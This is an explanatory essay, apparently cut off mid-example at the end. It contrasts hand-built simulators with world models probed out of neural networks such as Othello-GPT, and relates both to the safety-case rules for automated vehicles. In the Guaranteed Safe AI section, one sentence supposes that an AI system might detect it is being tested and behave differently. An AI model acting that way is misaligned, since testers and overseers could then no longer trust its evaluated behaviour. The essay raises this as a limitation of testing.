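# What a designed simulator provides that a world model read out of a neural network does not

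## What is a designed simulator, and what is a world model read out of a network?

A world model is a representation of an environment that a person or machine can use to work out the environment's current state or what will happen next. Engineers write some world models by hand, such as flight simulators, the physics engines of video games, and the programs that keep track of the board in computer chess. Others form inside neural networks during training, even though the training only rewards predicting the next word or move. Quanta Magazine reports that three of the best-known AI researchers, Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio, all consider world models essential for building AI.

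The origin of a world model matters when someone wants to rely on it, for example in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context of use. The user of a simulator can look up what each variable stands for, give it a value and run the program, whereas someone using a representation inside a network starts with thousands of unlabelled numbers and has to train a second, smaller model to translate them. Four properties affect how strong either is as evidence: whether it can be used to work out what would have happened had one thing been different, whether anyone knows the range of situations for which it holds, whether its variables keep their meanings when the network changes, and whether anyone can check its predictions against one another. All four depend on what simulators and network representations are, and on how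 researchers find a world model in a network.

### The parts of a simulator

A designed simulator is a program with a state, a transition rule and an output rule, all of which its builders specified and can inspect. The state is a list of values that describes the simulated world at one moment. The transition rule takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The output rule takes a state and returns whatever an observer of that world would see. With s for the state, a for the action and o for the output, the whole design fits in two lines:

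sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

oₜ = O(sₜ)

If the simulator includes randomness, T draws the next state from a probability distribution. A user who saves the random seed can still repeat a run exactly.

The board game Othello is a small example, and much of the research on world models in networks uses it. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player without a legal move misses the turn. The state in an Othello simulator has 65 entries, one for whether each square is black, white or empty and one for whose turn it is. The transition rule adds the disc, flips the trapped ones and passes the turn. The output rule might return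 a picture of the board or the list of legal moves.

A user of this program can put the board in any state, including states that no legal game reaches, and run it forward for as many moves as they need. They can then rerun it with one disc or one move changed. Larger simulators work the same way. Marcus points out in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that every physics engine and every video game keeps a record of entities with their locations, properties and motions, and that classical software design centres on such explicit models.

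The computer scientist Jacob Andreas has proposed a scale that ranks models by the questions they can answer, with simulators at the top. Melanie Mitchell explains it in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* using models of the solar system. A look-up table, at the bottom of the scale, holds memorised answers to a fixed set of questions. A map of the planets can answer more questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, but none about the future. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, shows where the planets will be relative to one another at different points in their orbits. Only a gravitational simulator can work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Mitchell adds that each model also needs a user who can do the remaining work.

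### How researchers read a board out of Othello-GPT

A neural network comes without a list of variables. It passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long vector of numbers, the activations, as input for the next layer. Training adjusts the network's weights until the final output fits the training data, but it does not specify what any intermediate activation represents.

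Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, asked whether a network trained only on lists of Othello moves would learn to represent the board. Their network, Othello-GPT, is a small network built like the GPT language models, with 8 layers and a vector of 512 activations per layer for each move in the game. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc. They trained it to predict the next move on 20 million synthetic games, sampled at random from the tree of legal games, and gave it neither the rules nor the layout of the squares. On games outside the training set, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. For a second version, trained on about 110,000 championship games between human players, the rate was 5.17%.

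Memorisation does not explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another network on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, which removes a quarter of the game tree, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

They looked for the board with probes, which are small models trained to predict some variable of the environment from a network's activations. They ran the network on the first moves of a game, recorded the 512 activations at one layer, and computed the true board with a hand-written Othello program. They repeated this for many positions, fit a classifier to 80% of the pairs of activations and boards, and counted its errors on the remaining 20%. This kind of probing therefore needs a trustworthy account of the state before it can begin.

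A linear probe multiplies the activations by a matrix to get three scores for each square, then converts them into probabilities that the square is black, white or empty. For the whole board, the matrix has 512 × 64 × 3, or 98,304, fitted numbers. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer between the activations and the scores, which lets it combine activations in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

As a baseline, guessing "empty" every time is wrong for about 47% of squares. Linear probes erred on 27 to 29% of squares on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. They did only slightly better on the trained network, where their error never fell below 20%. The error of nonlinear probes stayed around 25% on the untrained network but fell to 1.7% in the seventh layer of the trained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents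 the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned the second half of that conclusion. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, whatever their colour. Nanda and colleagues therefore relabelled each square as mine, yours or empty from that player's perspective. A linear probe on this network classifies about 75% of squares correctly with the labels black, white and empty, and 99.6% at the best layer with the new labels. The old labels do worse because the direction in activation space that corresponds to a black disc on black's turn corresponds to a white disc on white's turn, so a single linear rule for "black" has to fit two opposite patterns and fails at both. A nonlinear probe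 can handle this by combining the relative colour with whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues also found a linear direction for discs flipped by the latest move.

Both teams then edited the activations and found that the network's predictions followed the altered board, which is evidence that the network uses what the probe reads. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the finding beyond one architecture in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, training seven language models on the game, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision, and very similar board features across models.

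These experiments gave rise to the idea that a network may hold an emergent world model, a representation of the environment's state that forms inside a network trained for another task. Researchers always work with a read-out world model, which is the emergent model as seen through a particular decoder. The designer of a simulator chose "black" and "white" as the values of a square, and any user can look that up, but someone who probes a network has to guess which values it uses. Nanda and colleagues warn of the danger of projecting one's preconceptions onto the network. An analyst who tried only the linear probe for black and white would have concluded that the network barely represented the board.

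### A definition of "world model" for networks

Three members of the original Othello team later turned this practice into a definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from a world W and an observation function α, which turns the world into input data X. The network f maps X to outputs Y. They cut it at some layer, so that f₁ takes the input to the activations Z and f₂ takes the activations on to the output. The activations contain a world model M if there is a function φ₁ from the world to M, and a function g from the activations to M, such that

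φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The equation describes a diagram with two routes from the world to the model. The direct route, φ₁, records what stands on each square of the Othello board. The indirect route writes down the moves (α), passes them through the lower layers of the network (f₁) and applies the probe (g). The diagram commutes if both routes always end at the same board. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately, which allows for a network that mixes a world model with rules of thumb, as later work suggests Othello-GPT does.

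Both φ₁ and g must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance, such as linear maps or functions that read a single neuron. Otherwise, g could do the whole computation itself, and nearly any set of activations would meet the definition. Good performance does not count towards meeting it. A program that stored every tic-tac-toe sequence in a table would predict the next board perfectly, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see no use in saying it has a model of the game.

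Further conditions rule out trivial cases. One is that the world model must be "learned", meaning that no equally simple function extracts it directly from the input. The occupancy of Othello squares fails this test, because a square is occupied once its token has appeared in the list of moves, and a linear function of the input can detect that. The colours pass, since they depend on the order of the moves and on all the flips. Hidden dynamics that a network appears to have reconstructed may also fail, because they may already have been in its data. By a theorem of Floris Takens, a long enough series of single measurements from a dynamical system usually contains an image of the full system.

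A world model is "emergent" if no simple function recovers it from the output. This excludes, for example, a representation of sentiment in a network whose task is to report sentiment. A world model is "causal" if its value predicts some varying aspect of what the network goes on to do. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* gives the example of a neuron that Alec Radford and coworkers found in 2017 in a network trained to continue Amazon reviews. The neuron's activation tracked the reviewer's mood. When they fixed it at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "causally complete" if it entirely determines the output, which they think is unlikely outside synthetic tasks. They speculate that the most one can hope for in general-purpose systems is a "local" world model,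 valid for a subset of the states of the world.

### A description and a procedure

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model covers only state. It does not require that the model be able to simulate the results of actions, and they leave criteria for that to future work. Their M corresponds to s in the two lines that define a simulator, and nothing in their definition corresponds to T. A simulator is a procedure that anyone can run from a state they choose, whereas a probe takes activations and returns a description of a state, so a decoded board is a map on Andreas's scale.

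The network itself can supply the missing rule, since feeding Othello-GPT one more move and applying the probe again produces the next board. But nobody specified how the network computes that board, and the probe reads out only the result. A high probe score does not establish whether the same computation would work from another starting point.

Researchers have begun to look inside networks for the rules of Othello as well as the state of the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, argue that decoding states reveals little about how a model captures the structure of its data. They sort illegal moves into those on an occupied square, those that trap no discs, and those that would have been legal on the opponent's turn. Linear probes on the activations after layer 5 distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and the kinds of illegal move from each other. They also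 built a detector that needs no labels for illegal moves and only measures how much the activations change from one move to the next. It ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure rises to about 75% when they first re-express the activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them into many features, few of which are active at once.

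The 0.01% figure in *Emergent World Representations* counts only the network's top prediction. In the same study, Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network puts on illegal moves grows as a game goes on, reaching 7.1% at the 58th move. Their probes show that the activations contain information about whether a move is legal. But detecting an illegal move is a much more limited ability than computing the board that follows a legal one, and they have not yet tested whether the directions they found causally affect the network's choice of moves.

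A learned world-model module is a third kind of object, between the probe and the simulator. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a world model is usually a separate component that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, so that the agent can try out plans before acting. Designers sometimes write this component, as with the rules of chess in a chess program, and sometimes train it, as David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber did in 2018. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg remark that such a module is not mysterious, because its designers decided where it sits and how it learns. A user can call a trained module with a state and an action, as with a simulator, but its transition rule is a neural network, and the state it passes along may be a vector of activations that needs a probe before anyone can read it. By the definition above, a trained module does not even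 have to contain a world model M.

### What accurate decoding does not establish

Even as a description of state, a read-out world model rests on the inference from "a probe can predict this variable" to "the network represents this variable". One weakness of this inference is that the probe may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same at each occurrence, and trained the same probes to predict those tags. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising the tag for each word. The linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, while a nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two did about equally well on the real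 task, but the nonlinear probe could learn almost any labelling, so its success reveals little about ELMo.

Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The measure remains in use, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes low selectivity as a sign that one cannot tell what a probe has exploited. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that a word such as "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas its tag in the control task never varies. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, so the comparison is between a task that involves context and one that does not.

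For Othello-GPT, this worry has a fairly good answer. The nonlinear probes could compute a good deal on their own, but they still got a quarter of the squares wrong when reading from an untrained network. A linear probe later succeeded too, which makes it even less likely that the probe is doing the computing.

A second reason for caution is that the input may give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read every score between a floor, which is what a declared set of simple inputs already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict at best:

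share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The scores here are R² values, the share of a variable's variance that a prediction accounts for. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Garg trained small networks to pool the results of several studies into one estimate, a task with a known best solution, and then moved them to unfamiliar data. The new data were less informative, so the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's R² fell with it, from 0.64 to 0.40, which on its own could look like decay in the representation. But the share recovered went from 78% to 82%, so the network was still extracting about as much of what was there. In Othello, a natural floor would be a board on which every disc keeps the colour it was played in, since that takes no knowledge of flipping. Garg computed floors from the input text for four well-known probing studies,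 of Othello boards, geography, truth and user demographics. Some of the claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

The most direct demonstration repeats an analysis by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark. They reported in 2024 that linear probes on Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, recover the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures, and they read this as evidence of a coherent representation of the world. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) replaced the activations with static word vectors but kept the published data (some 39,600 places and 37,500 people), the split into training and test items, and the linear decoder. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers, 300 in this case, that summarises which other words a word tends to appear near. A word has the same vector in every context, and no network processes the name.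 The vector for "New York" is the average of the vectors for "New" and "York", or a single stored entry where the vocabulary has one.

The static vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on Llama-2 had reached 0.88 to 0.91 and 0.79 to 0.84. So word associations alone could explain about half the variance. Barenholtz then tested how much of the language models' lead comes from working out which place or person a name refers to, using vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which assigns one static vector to each Wikipedia article. For the items that have such a vector, the table compares the results with those of Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

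| Source of the vectors | Places: R², latitude / longitude | Places: median error | Year of death: R² | Year of death: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
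| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Measured by R², the article vectors match Pythia on places and nearly match Llama-2 on dates. But their typical error in kilometres is twice Pythia's and three times Llama-2's. R² obscures this difference because it mostly measures coarse sorting. Simply predicting the average position of places in the same country gives R² scores of 0.96 and 0.97. Within a country, where a map ought to help, even Llama-2 orders places poorly, with a correlation of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, though GloVe's is only about 0.05. When Barenholtz held out a whole continent from the probe's training, every representation, including Llama-2's, did worse than guessing the average position of the held-out places.

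The results were similar for inner states. Other groups had decoded pain and emotion from language models, using controls meant to rule out vocabulary as the explanation, such as forbidding the writer of a test story to name the emotion in it. Static vectors passed those controls too. They ranked a sentence about pain above a matched control 85 to 88% of the time, compared with 91 to 100% for 25 language models.

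Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models. Their remaining advantage might reflect richer word associations or something different in kind, and the comparison cannot show which. The comparison also favored the article vectors, which were given each item's identity, while a language model has to infer it from the name, and which were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the test items. The largest network tested has 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's far larger models. The study does undercut the inference that a network has built a world model because information about the world can be decoded from it. It casts doubt on whether the geography in Llama-2 is "learned" in the sense of the 2025 definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg had already said that Gurnee and Tegmark's result would need more work on that point.

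Static vectors also cannot show how a network's behaviour changes when someone edits its representation. Barenholtz cites the Othello experiments as an example of this kind of evidence. The evidence for a world model is stronger for Othello-GPT than for the maps and timelines, both because no simple function of the move list gives the colours of the discs and because editing the decoded board changes the moves that the network predicts.

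## What does a safety case need from a model of the world?

A safety case consists of claims about a system, evidence such as test results and analyses, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. The main claim for a self-driving vehicle is that it is free from unreasonable risk, as the law firm commentary *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026) explains.

The manufacturer of a driverless shuttle on a hospital campus might claim that the shuttle always stops in time for a pedestrian who steps out at least 20 m ahead. Engineers can test this on a track with a soft dummy, but the claim covers far more situations than they can stage. Ten speeds, ten distances, five road surfaces, five kinds of light and four ways of walking already make 10,000 combinations. At 15 minutes each, testing them all would take 2,500 hours.

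The engineers therefore need a model of the world. They might run a few dozen of the combinations on the track, show that a simulator reproduces the results, and use the simulator to test the rest. Their argument then also depends on the claim that the simulator is right about cases nobody has tried. Any safety case depends on a claim like this if it covers situations that people cannot all test in reality, so it has to show that its model is credible.

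### A shuttle and a pedestrian

The simplest version of the shuttle case takes one line of arithmetic. The shuttle is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into its lane 20 m ahead and stands still. It takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², which means that it loses 5 m/s of speed every second. With v for the speed, t for the reaction time and a for the braking rate,

stopping distance = vt + v²/2a = 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 5 + 10 = 15 m

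The shuttle brakes firmly and stops 5 m short of the pedestrian. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver-assistance systems, defines a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent it.

A designed simulator of this scene needs a state with three entries: the gap to the pedestrian, the shuttle's speed and the time since the pedestrian appeared. At each time step, the transition rule shortens the gap by the distance travelled and, once 0.5 s have passed, lowers the speed. The output rule returns whether the gap has reached zero. A user can set the reaction time and the braking rate as parameters. On a slippery road where the shuttle can brake at only 3 m/s², it would need 5 + 16.7 = 21.7 m to stop and would hit the pedestrian.

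The neural network that drives the shuttle is another possible source of evidence. Suppose a probe reads a gap of 20 m and a speed of 10 m/s from the network's activations. Both values may be correct, but the safety claim depends on the 15 m, and neither includes the reaction time or the state of the brakes.

### What the European Union requires of a simulator

The European Union has detailed requirements that a simulator must meet before a manufacturer can use it as evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, including those that, like the shuttle, carry passengers within a predefined area. It defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in a similar service. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle stays under safe control in all conditions that can occur within its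 operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is built for), including conditions that nobody tested.

Approval may draw on simulation, track tests and driving on public roads, but never on simulation alone. The authority must run or witness a minimum set of physical tests. In one, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h.

Part 4 of the regulation's Annex III covers the credibility of simulation, and its 2022 text is still in force. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly to add rules for automated valet parking, and did not change Part 4.

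The assessment must end by defining an envelope, the limits within which the simulator can support the vehicle's approval. To define it, the manufacturer identifies the parameter space that simulation can assess, lists the validation scenarios with the limits of their parameters, and justifies the modelling assumptions. An envelope for the shuttle might include speeds up to 12 m/s, gaps from 10 to 60 m, and dry or wet asphalt. The manufacturer could not then use a simulated stop on ice to support approval, however realistic it looked.

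Part 4 separates verification, which checks whether the program correctly implements its mathematical model, from validation, which checks whether that model matches the real world. For verification, the manufacturer documents tests of the code, including comparisons with exact solutions where these exist, and estimates the numerical errors. The exact solution for the shuttle's braking distance is 10 m. A simulator that uses the speed at the start of each time step gets 10.5 m with steps of 0.1 s and 10.05 m with steps of 0.01 s. An engineer can see from this that the error comes from the step size, and can shorten the steps until the error is as small as the safety case requires.

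The manufacturer must also search the range of input parameters widely enough to find combinations that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic, and vary the parameters to find which affect the results most. According to the regulation, verification gives assurance about inputs that nobody can test. That assurance depends on a written model to compare the program with. Someone who trains a network to drive has no written model of the computation inside it.

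Simulated traffic often includes chance, for example in the moment a pedestrian starts to walk. The European Commission requires manufacturers to characterise the variance of such models and to ensure that they can be re-executed deterministically. An engineer who finds a collision in run 4,812 can then repeat that run with the same pedestrian and stronger brakes. Part 4 also distinguishes closed-loop testing, in which simulated road users respond to the vehicle, from open-loop testing, in which the vehicle meets a recorded situation that cannot respond. In an open-loop test, if the shuttle brakes earlier than it did in the recording, a cyclist behind it keeps riding as recorded and may pass through the shuttle.

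Several clauses require manufacturers to store every version of the simulator that produced certification data, describe what changed between releases, and be able to trace each result to the version and set-up that produced it. Manufacturers must keep the data complete, accurate and consistent across releases. They must also run consistency checks whenever the data allow it, and the simulator's output must make such checks possible, for instance by containing redundant information. If the shuttle simulator records both position and speed, the change in position over a second has to match the average speed during that second.

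To validate the simulator, the manufacturer compares simulated behaviour with real behaviour on measures such as position, speed or when braking starts, and shows that the agreement meets thresholds set in advance. The validation scenarios should cover as much as possible of the domain in which the simulator will serve as evidence. The authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests.

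Finally, the manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and propagates it to the results. Suppose the shuttle's reaction time is between 0.4 and 0.6 s and its braking rate is between 4 and 6 m/s². The stopping distance then ranges from 4 + 8.3 = 12.3 m to 6 + 12.5 = 18.5 m. Even in the worst case the shuttle stops in time, but its margin shrinks from the original 5 m to 1.5 m. Where the results are uncertain, the regulation requires suitable safety margins.

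Part 4 sets no numerical threshold for agreement between simulation and reality, so the manufacturer must propose and justify a tolerance. It also requires enough validation scenarios for the simulator to perform "in the same manner" outside them, but no finite set of scenarios can guarantee that. Part 4's requirements apply to any simulation model, whether engineers wrote the model's rules or trained it, so a learned world-model module could in principle qualify if its developers could supply the same documents.

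### The United Nations rules of June 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and their virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

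The rules consist of two parallel texts. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, while a Global Technical Regulation serves as a template for others, such as the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both centre on a safety case instead of fixed test procedures. The manufacturer must argue that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The binding text is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the contracting parties on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

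Sidley reports that the draft required simulation tools to be credible and understood well enough that people could rely on both their results and their stated limitations. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposed amendment from June that would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. This closely resembles the European envelope.

The UN Regulation appears to go further on coverage than the European regulation, where Part 4 only says that manufacturers may use coverage metrics when they explore combinations of parameters. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph of the UN Regulation under which the safety case must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" (ODD is the operational design domain). Another paragraph has assessors check that simulation, track and road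 tests together cover enough to support the claims. Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing these passages.

The UN rules also bar vehicles from relying on systems that modify themselves by learning in real time, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. The network that an assessor examines should therefore be the one that drives, at least until the manufacturer releases an update. After an update, anything learned about the inside of the network must either still hold or be established again.

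### Prediction, assurance and proof

A model that predicts well may still be of little use in a safety case. Zou (2026) distinguishes prediction from assurance in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, written for the University of York's centre for the assurance of autonomous systems. Prediction estimates how the world is likely to develop, while assurance seeks justified confidence that a system stays acceptably safe, and also has to consider what could happen when assumptions fail, sensors degrade or rare events coincide.

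In Zou's example, a predictive model may learn that poor visibility is associated with a higher risk of collision. A safety engineer needs to know how safety would change if visibility got worse, which is a question about cause and effect. Correlations can even point the wrong way. Suppose the shuttle always slows to 6 m/s in fog, so that its stopping distance in otherwise the same conditions is 3 + 3.6 = 6.6 m. Its driving records would then associate fog with short stops. A model that learned only this association might also predict a short stop in fog at 10 m/s, although the shuttle would need 15 m even if the fog did not delay its reaction.

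According to Zou, today's world models usually leave out operational assumptions, bounds on uncertainty, causal dependencies and safety constraints. The same limit may also mean different things in simulators, planners, runtime monitors and the safety case, which makes them hard to keep consistent. The post explains why accurate forecasts are not enough for a safety case, but it reports no experiment and does not show that a learned model could not represent what today's models leave out.

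Some AI safety researchers want something closer to proof than assurance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, and supplies a proof, a bound on the probability of failure or a comparable guarantee.

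The shuttle shows how the components fit together. Suppose the specification is that the shuttle, travelling at no more than 10 m/s, never touches a pedestrian who appears at least 20 m ahead and stands still. Suppose also that the world model allows any reaction time up to 0.6 s and any braking rate of at least 4 m/s². Stopping distance grows with speed and reaction time and shrinks with stronger braking, so the shuttle never needs more than 18.5 m, the worst case calculated above. This calculation covers infinitely many cases, which no series of tests could do. But the guarantee holds only for conditions the model allows. On ice, where the shuttle might brake at 2 m/s², it would need 30 m with its normal reaction time, and the proof would not apply because the model left out ice.

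For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should over-approximate them, meaning that it should allow too many possible futures rather than too few. For the shuttle, this could mean letting the pedestrian move anywhere a person could reach in the time available. A safety check based on this kind of model may reject a safe shuttle, but it is less likely to approve a dangerous one. Critics doubt that anyone can write such a model for an open environment.

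They argue against relying on tests alone because tests only support conclusions about conditions like those of the test. If a vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one in a million miles. That estimate could stop holding if human drivers got used to automated vehicles and drove more aggressively around them. An AI system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. They believe high confidence requires a positive safety case with quantifiable guarantees.

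Dalrymple and colleagues see a role for looking inside networks. If two components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Researchers might be able to make a similar argument about a single network by taking apart its internal representations. Such an argument would strengthen conclusions drawn from tests, but Dalrymple and colleagues still expect an explicit world model to be necessary for highly capable systems.

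### Four properties that can be tested

These rules and proposals yield four properties that a model of the world needs to support claims about untried situations. The four properties don't guarantee accuracy, since a simulator with the wrong braking rate could have them all and still give the wrong stopping distance. This is why Part 4 also requires validation against real data. A read-out world model needs the same validation.

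A model answers counterfactual queries if a user can change one condition of a particular case, keep everything else the same and get the outcome. The user can test the model by comparing its answers with outcomes known from real trials or a trusted calculation. In the shuttle example, if the user lowers the braking rate from 5 to 3 m/s² and keeps the pedestrian, the speed and the reaction time the same, the correct answer is a collision.

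Coverage is the set of states and conditions in which someone has shown that the model holds, and how much of the relevant range that set fills. To test it, an assessor draws new cases from the declared set and checks whether the errors stay within the stated tolerance. The assessor must also be able to tell, before seeing the outcome, whether a new case falls inside the set. For example, a shuttle simulator validated on dry and wet asphalt should come with a way to recognise that an icy road is outside its set.

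A variable keeps a stable meaning if the same definition or decoder still gives the right values after the system changes. To check this, the assessor applies the old probe, without retraining it, to the updated network and compares its readings with the true values for the same cases. If the true gap is 20 m and the probe read 20 m before the update but reads 14 m afterwards, the meaning has shifted. Training a new probe may recover the correct value, but it doesn't restore a safety argument that relied on the old one.

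An assessor can check a model's consistency if the model gives at least two ways to work out the same quantity, or if all its predictions must obey certain rules. The assessor then counts the disagreements and violations. If the model gives a gap of 20 m, a closing speed of 10 m/s and a time to collision of 3 s at constant speed, the assessor can tell without measuring the real scene that at least one value is wrong, because covering 20 m at 10 m/s takes 2 s. A stricter test is soundness, which requires that the model never predict a continuation that the true rules forbid, such as a shuttle gaining speed on a level road with its brakes fully applied.

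The table sets the properties against the clauses of Part 4 and the other sources that support them.

| Property | Measured result | Clauses in Part 4 of the EU regulation | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual queries | Error on cases with one condition changed | Closed-loop testing (2.2, a definition); deterministic re-execution (3.2.6.4); perturbation of parameters (3.4.4.2) | Zou: reasoning about interventions |
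| Known coverage | Error on new cases inside the declared set; share of the relevant range that the set fills | Envelope of use (1.4); parameter space (3.3.1); exploration of inputs (3.4.2.3); validation scenarios (3.4.5.4.1) | Foretellix: coverage metrics and targets; Dalrymple and colleagues: all relevant future effects |
| Stable meaning | Error of the old definition or decoder on the new version | Description of changes (3.2.2); traceable versions (3.2.3.1); consistent data across releases (3.2.3.2) | Bennett Jones: no self-modification through real-time learning |
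| Checkable consistency | Number of disagreements and broken rules | Redundant output (3.2.6.3); consistency checks (3.4.2.4) | Zou: consistency across models and safety cases |

The support is strongest for coverage and consistency, which Part 4 addresses directly. It never uses the word "counterfactual", but it requires sensitivity analysis, for which engineers must be able to change one condition and rerun a case. The need for stable meaning is also inferred. Part 4 requires manufacturers to record changes between versions but does not forbid changes in what a variable means. However, it lets them reuse results from earlier credibility assessments, and an old result remains valid for a new version only if its variables still stand for the same things.

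The Commission wrote these clauses for simulation tools, so applying them to a representation inside a driving network is an analogy. A manufacturer can look inside its own network without satisfying Part 4. The comparison becomes relevant when the manufacturer wants to use what it finds as evidence about untested situations.

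## Can a read-out world model answer "what would happen if"?

A probe on the shuttle's driving network might read a gap of 20 m and a speed of 10 m/s. To find out what would happen at 12 m/s, someone has to change the network's internal representation of speed and run the remaining layers. In experiments on small networks, this works in some environments but fails in others, even where the probe reads the state almost perfectly. Everything else must also stay the same, which takes some care even in a designed simulator.

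### Pearl's three levels

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Association concerns what tends to go together, such as how often the shuttle's records show a collision on wet roads. Intervention concerns what will happen if someone acts, for instance by raising the shuttle's speed to 12 m/s. A counterfactual concerns a particular event that has already happened. If the shuttle hit someone at 12 m/s, would it have stopped at 10 m/s? The notation differs accordingly:

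association: P(y | x)

intervention: P(y | do(x))

counterfactual: P(yₓ | x′, y′)

The expression do(x) means that someone sets X to x, rather than observing that X has that value. The counterfactual expression is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented drug to show how much the answers can differ. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. The drug helps them and harms everyone else. Doctors give it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have in this example. The drug therefore looks good in the records, where 74% of treated patients survive and only 32% of untreated ones do. Yet if doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they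 gave it to no one. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived if they had taken it.

All these figures follow from one set of equations. But Bareinboim and colleagues prove that someone who has only data from one level can almost never answer questions at a higher level without adding assumptions about the mechanisms. Pearl points out that even a controlled experiment is not enough to answer counterfactual questions, because nobody can go back and observe the treated patients without the drug.

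### A counterfactual in three steps

Suppose the shuttle was travelling at 12 m/s when a pedestrian stepped out 20 m ahead. On a dry road, where it brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 6 + 14.4 = 20.4 m to stop, so it would have hit the pedestrian at about 2 m/s. The logged impact speed was 6.8 m/s. An investigator wants to know whether the shuttle would have stopped in time if it had been travelling at 10 m/s.

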